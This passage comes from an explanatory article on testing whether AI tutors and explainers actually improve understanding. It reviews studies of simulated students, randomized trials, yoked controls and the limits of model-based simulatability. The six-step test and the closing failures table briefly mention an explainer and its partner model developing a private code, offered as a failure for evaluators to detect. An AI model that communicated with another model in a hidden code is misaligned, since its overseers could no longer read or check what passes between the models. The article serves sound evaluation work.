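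| Simulated student | Same kind of move | Both right or both wrong | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act like a student | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1, also given a summary of how this pupil behaved | 51% | 68% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on real dialogues | 67% | 57% | 7% |
| The same Llama model, after DPO on the seven measures | 68% | 58% | 5% |

The instructions in the first row come, with minor changes, from the prompt that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave their simulated student. With these instructions, GPT-4.1 was right too often, but its figure in the third column is respectable because most of the pupils' replies were also right. It also asked for information too often and wrote too much. Pupils averaged about 4 words per reply, while GPT-4.1 averaged about 11 even with a real dialogue to imitate, and the fine-tuned Llama model averaged about 2 after DPO.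 When a tutor suggested entering the answer, the pupil wrote "yes", while one prompted model thanked the tutor and said which answer it had chosen.

The scores for matching errors are very low, but the test is very hard. Two pupils at the same point in the same conversation might well make different mistakes, and nobody knows how well a perfect simulator would score. A tutor in training needs simulated students who, as a group, make the mistakes that children make about as often as children make them, even if none of them predicts a particular child. The excess of correct answers is therefore a more serious problem than the low match on individual errors. Scarlatos and colleagues also found that some real pupils were terse, some talkative and some persistently helpless, while the models replied in much the same way whichever pupil they were simulating, which gives a tutor little practice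 in adapting to different students.

EDUARDO tried to avoid fake mistakes by not giving its student model a role to play, so the tutor has to find out what the model really gets wrong. But the student is Llama, which may slip on a long calculation but is unlikely to have a twelve-year-old's misconceptions about square roots. Similarly, when Qwen stood in for the volunteers who judged AI-written texts, it was right far more often than they were.

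The short replies also matter for EDUARDO because its reward depends on what the student has written down. This suits a simulated student, a language model that sets out its reasoning at length, but a pupil who answers "81" or "yes" writes down very little, even if they have followed every step. The tutor may have learned to ask for justifications partly because its simulated student gives detailed ones.

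PEARL's simulator did better on a different test. Experts tried to tell its replies from those of real pupils on the same tutoring platform and were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a reply can sound like a pupil's without being what pupils usually say at that point. Neither test checks whether the simulator correctly predicts how a student would have responded if the tutor had said something else, which is what reinforcement learning relies on most. A recorded dialogue contains only the pupil's response to the message the tutor sent.

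### Trials with real students

The four papers on dialogue tutors report no tests with real students, and such tests are rare in the field. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Fifteen optimized a tutor specifically for teaching, and 14 used simulated students. Only nine estimated what the student knew, used the estimate to choose a teaching action, and then measured some outcome for the student or the task.

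The closest large trial took place in ten high schools in Taipei, where students learned Python programming over five months. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave all students the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed to avoid giving answers until a student had made a real effort. They randomly assigned students to get practice problems either in a fixed order from easy to hard or in an order an algorithm chose for each student.

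The algorithm keeps a set of guesses about the student's starting level, how fast they learn and how good they could become, and updates them with a particle filter, as the teaching system for the mud-avoiding robot did. Some of its evidence comes from the student's questions to the chatbot, since a student who keeps asking for the answer probably understands less than one who asks what a line of code does. The algorithm then simulates many possible sequences of easier and harder problems, picks the one that should lead to the most learning, and gives the student the first problem in it. It plans again after the student has worked on that problem. The researchers set up the algorithm's model of learning with data from earlier students in a pilot study.

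At the end, students took a written exam without any AI. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those given the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, which would move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. A further analysis suggested that they did better because they were more engaged with the practice.

This is good evidence that a policy for choosing problems can help real students. EDUARDO could not be rewarded for that kind of decision because each of its dialogues covered a single problem. Both groups used the same chatbot, so the result isn't evidence about training the tutor's side of the conversation. To test that, researchers could reverse the design of Chung and colleagues by giving everyone the same problems and randomly assigning students to a chatbot with or without the training.

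## Testing whether the explainee understands more

Randomly assigning students to tutors can show that students did better with one tutor than with another. To find out why, researchers also need suitable comparison groups and a test that measures understanding. Suppose a developer has trained an explainer to teach people how a program labels photographs of spiders, beetles, bees and flies, and wants to know whether the explainer works.

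### A test in six steps

1. Decide what people should be able to do afterwards. Here, they should be able to predict the program's label for a photograph, including when the label is wrong. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates an explanation's usefulness from its plausibility and its faithfulness. Predicting labels is a test of usefulness only.
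2. Measure that ability before explaining anything, for example with a quiz on 20 photographs. Every group should take the quiz, because people may learn from it.
3. Assign people at random to the trained explainer or to one of three comparison groups. One group sees labelled photographs without explanations, another gets explanations picked at random, and another gets a fixed sequence prepared by a good teacher.
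4. Test everyone on new photographs. As in the quizzes on Japanese characters, the program should get about half of them wrong. Some should also separate features that usually go together, such as a fly with two of its five eyes hidden.
5. If a model listener or simulator took part in training, repeat the test with a model that did not. Explanations in a private code would fail here.
6. Repeat the test with people. Success with simulated students is only a reason to continue. HD-RL's randomised experiment did reach this step.

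The group without explanations shows how much people learn from practice and examples. The random group shows how much they gain from any explanation, and the group given the teacher's sequence shows whether training the teacher increased that gain.

If a study asks people to rate explanations, a control group that gets none has nothing to rate. *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (2021) describes a control group that instead got irrelevant reasons for choosing between meetings, such as "Alice should attend the first meeting because it is spring". Useful explanations should at least get better ratings than these.

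### Giving people someone else's sequence

Testing an adaptive explainer also requires a comparison that education researchers call a yoked control. Each person who uses the explainer gets a partner with a similar starting score, and the partner receives exactly the sequence that the explainer chose for the first person. Partners take the same quizzes along the way, but their answers don't affect what they see next.

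Both groups then receive the same explanations, in the same orders and of the same length. They differ only in whether the sequence responded to the mistakes of the person receiving it. With invented scores out of 20, the results might look like this:

| Group | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs only | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Random explanations | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Teacher's fixed sequence | 8 | 14 | 6 |
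| Sequence chosen for someone else | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Sequence chosen for this person | 8 | 15 | 7 |

The adaptive explainer beats random explanations by four photographs. Giving people someone else's sequence also beats random explanations, by two photographs, so matching the sequence to the person accounts for only two of the four. The adaptive explainer beats the teacher's sequence by just one photograph, which may not justify training it.

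In the experiment with Japanese characters, for example, swapped sequences would have covered the same range of categories as the originals. In *Leveraging Cognitive States for Adaptive Scaffolding of Understanding in Explanatory Tasks* (2025), a robot monitored 15 people's social cues to choose how to help them, and gave another 15 people only affirmations. Any difference between these groups could come from the kind of help rather than from the monitoring. In *Let people fail!* (2024), people who received adaptive explanations took more actions during a timed training task than people who received standard ones, but the adaptive explanations were also about a word shorter. Swapped explanations would have been as short as the adaptive ones.

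If everyone makes the same mistakes, someone else's sequence will fit almost as well, so the comparison will show little difference even if the explainer judges people correctly. In a conversation, someone else's sequence would also include answers to questions the partner never asked, which might confuse the partner and make the adaptive explainer look better than it is. A fairer test for conversations would let the system respond to the partner's questions normally but choose its explanations using another person's partner model.

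Munduku (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, used a swap to test personalized explanations of recommendations. First, 122 people wrote their interpretations of four offers, including a phone plan and a meal-kit service. Software used these texts to estimate how much each person emphasized six kinds of information, such as price, access and availability. Each person later read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert, each with an explanation of six sentences. The sentences were the same for everyone, but their order varied:

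| Basis for the order | Correct answers | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own profile | 86.5% | 39.3% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% | 41.0% |
| Average profile of the other participants | 63.9% | 45.9% |
| A language model's choice, using the person's own profile | 73.0% | 45.9% |

Everyone read one explanation of each type, and a rotating schedule spread the types across the four recommendations. The difference between 86.5% and 66.0% is therefore good evidence that matching the order to the person mattered. Acceptance did not differ significantly, so people understood more without becoming detectably easier to persuade.

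Even so, 20 points is a surprisingly large effect for reordering six short sentences that people could read for as long as they liked, so the experiment should be repeated. The explanation disappeared before the questions appeared, so the better order may have helped people remember the facts rather than understand them. Each profile also stayed fixed. The experiment therefore supports using what an explainer already knows about a person, but it did not test adapting during a conversation.

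### Simulators that ignore the explanation

Asking a language model to predict another model's outputs is much cheaper than recruiting people to do it, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, reports how this can go wrong. The models to be explained were text classifiers, which sorted film reviews by sentiment or short biographies by profession, for example. Language models acted as simulators, predicting a classifier's labels for 20 new texts. Depending on the version of the test, they first saw explanations, 20 examples with the classifier's labels, both or neither.

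The classifiers were wrong on half of the test texts. Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 100 texts. A simulator that always gives the correct label will match the classifier on the other 50, for a score of 0.5. To score 0.7, a simulator has to match the classifier on 70 texts. Even if it matches all 50 of the classifier's correct labels, it also has to match 20 of the 50 errors, or 40%. If it misses five of the correct labels, it has to match 25 errors, or 50%.

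On several sets of texts, simulators scored above 0.7 when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. They must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without seeing any of its answers, perhaps because the same texts mislead both. So even when a test includes many of the classifier's errors, researchers also need to measure the score without an explanation before they can attribute a high score to it.

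With the film reviews, simulators mostly judged the sentiment themselves instead of predicting the classifier's label. Given no examples or explanations, they agreed with the true sentiment more than 90% of the time, but with the classifier only about half the time. Across all the sets, the more successful kind of explanation typically added only one to three points for three of the four simulators, while explanations mostly lowered the score of the fourth, the weakest. Explicitly telling simulators to imitate the classifier, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered scores too.

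The content of an explanation could make little difference to the test score. To explain how a classifier recognized dentists, one method associated the class with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another listed academic words such as "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods had the same average score, 0.712, on a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons.

An obvious remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that the simulator has to work out what each label means. The researchers tested this with a deliberately empty explanation that only matched each numbered class to its real name. It scored 2.2 points higher than the best genuine method and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. When the class names were visible, it added only 0.2 points.

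The empty explanation reveals that Class 0 means "surgeon", but not how the classifier recognizes surgeons. Removing the class names from explanations would not fully prevent this leak, because a simulator can also infer "dentist" from "teeth". Some of the genuine methods may also have done well because they leaked labels. The researchers recommend always including a label-leaking explanation as a baseline, using several simulators, and testing on harder tasks and more of the classifier's errors. Real explanations helped most clearly on texts whose emotions were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

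The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations. But a stronger simulator would also be better at solving the task itself.

### People and models with the same explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from January 2026, compared human predictors with language models. Both saw a yes-or-no question, a model's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. They did this without an explanation in phase 1 and with the model's own explanation in phase 2.

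In one example, GPT-4 said that you can't replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars, explaining that the Oscars have different shapes and weights and would probably be damaged. The follow-up question was about Oscars altered to match the size, shape and weight of real pins. The first reason suggests that GPT-4's answer would change, but the second suggests that it would not.

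The 28 human participants were mostly frequent users of language models. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, so measuring only confidence would have made the explanations look very successful. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. It could also come from practice, because everyone saw the explanations in the second phase.

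Some explanations led people away from correctly predicting the model's answer. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that the model would label police work dangerous, but the model's answer didn't depend on that detail.

Explanations seemed to help the language models far more, by about 30 points for the weaker predictor (GPT-3.5) and 15 for the stronger one (GPT-4.1). But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. Here are the weaker predictor's results for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, with follow-up questions also written by GPT-4:

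| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Made a guess | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Correct when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Correct overall | 47.6% | 80.7% |

If the predictor had guessed more often but no more accurately, its overall score would have been 0.914 × 0.843, or about 77%. So about 29 of the 33 points came from guessing more often. The stronger predictor shows the same pattern. A model that guesses more often has gained confidence, much as the people did. A test of understanding should therefore make both kinds of predictor answer every question.

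The language models were also poor stand-ins for these people. Their yes-or-no predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time in both phases, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

### Comparing kinds of explanation

Hong and Roth used the two-phase method again in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), with GPT-5-mini as the predictor instead of people. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions.

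The models wrote some of the explanations themselves, either by reasoning step by step before answering or by justifying the answer afterwards. The others came from a method that removes parts of a passage to find which ones most influenced the answer. Hong and Roth put the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template, or had a language model reword the result.

They repeated the test for Llama-3-8B with DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor. They also trained small student models to imitate either Llama's answers alone or both its answers and its explanations. The students then answered new questions, given the passage but no explanation from Llama. The table shows how many percentage points explanations added to the rate of exactly matching answers in each test.

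| Explanation of Llama's answer | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +17.9 | +15.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 | −1.0 |
| Influential sentence and word together | +8.9 | +3.9 | −1.0 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Influential text, reworded | +1.7 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

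Step-by-step reasoning was the most useful in all three tests, and the smoother rewording did much worse than quoting the sentence. But much of the gain may have come from the predictor learning about the passage rather than about Llama. In the paper's formal description, the predictor receives the passage, yet the prompts printed for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 contain only the questions, Llama's answer and the explanation. If these were the full prompts, a quoted sentence would have given the predictor facts it otherwise lacked.

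One follow-up question, for instance, was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini guessed 1890. With the step-by-step reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. Anyone who had read the passage could have made the same prediction without knowing anything about the model.

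Other results suggest that the passage mattered. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 4.5 points. Hong and Roth found that Llama's own reasoning raised accuracy in predicting Llama by 24.0 points, while Mistral's reasoning raised it by 19.0 and Qwen's by 22.8. The quoted sentence that had helped GPT-5-mini so much did not help students who could read the passage.

This could also explain why step-by-step reasoning had no advantage over later justifications in the January study. Its questions were about general knowledge, so predictors had no missing passage to recover. In the June study, the student's gain of 15.3 points is better evidence that Llama's reasoning conveys something about how Llama answers. The student gained only 3.3 points from Mistral's reasoning, less than the 4.3 from its later justifications.

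### Failures and the tests that expose them

Most of these failures raise the score that a developer is watching, so the sign of trouble usually appears in some other measure.

| Failure | Visible sign | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The explainee feels surer but understands no more | Ratings or confidence rise much more than accuracy | Quizzes on new cases, before and after |
| Practice produces the improvement | People improve as much from examples alone | A group that gets no explanations |
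| The explainer gives more or better material, but does not fit it to the person | Adaptive explanations are longer or more varied than the comparison | Sequences chosen for someone else |
| The explanation gives away the answer | Performance drops when the help stops | New problems without help |
| The simulator solves the task itself | Its predictions hardly change when the explanation does | A no-explanation baseline, with many cases where the model is wrong |
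| The explanation reveals hidden labels | Scores jump only when the class names are hidden | An empty explanation that just names the class |
| The explanation supplies missing facts about the case | Another model's explanation helps almost as much | Predictors who can see the whole case |
| The simulator only becomes more willing to guess | It declines less often but is hardly more accurate when it guesses | Compulsory answers |
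| The explainer and its partner share a private code | False or irrelevant words affect the partner's answer | A listener that took no part in training |
| The simulator is unlike the people it represents | It is right more often, or makes different mistakes | The same test with people |
| The explanation gives a false cause | Predictions fail when the real cause changes | Cases that separate the stated cause from the real one |
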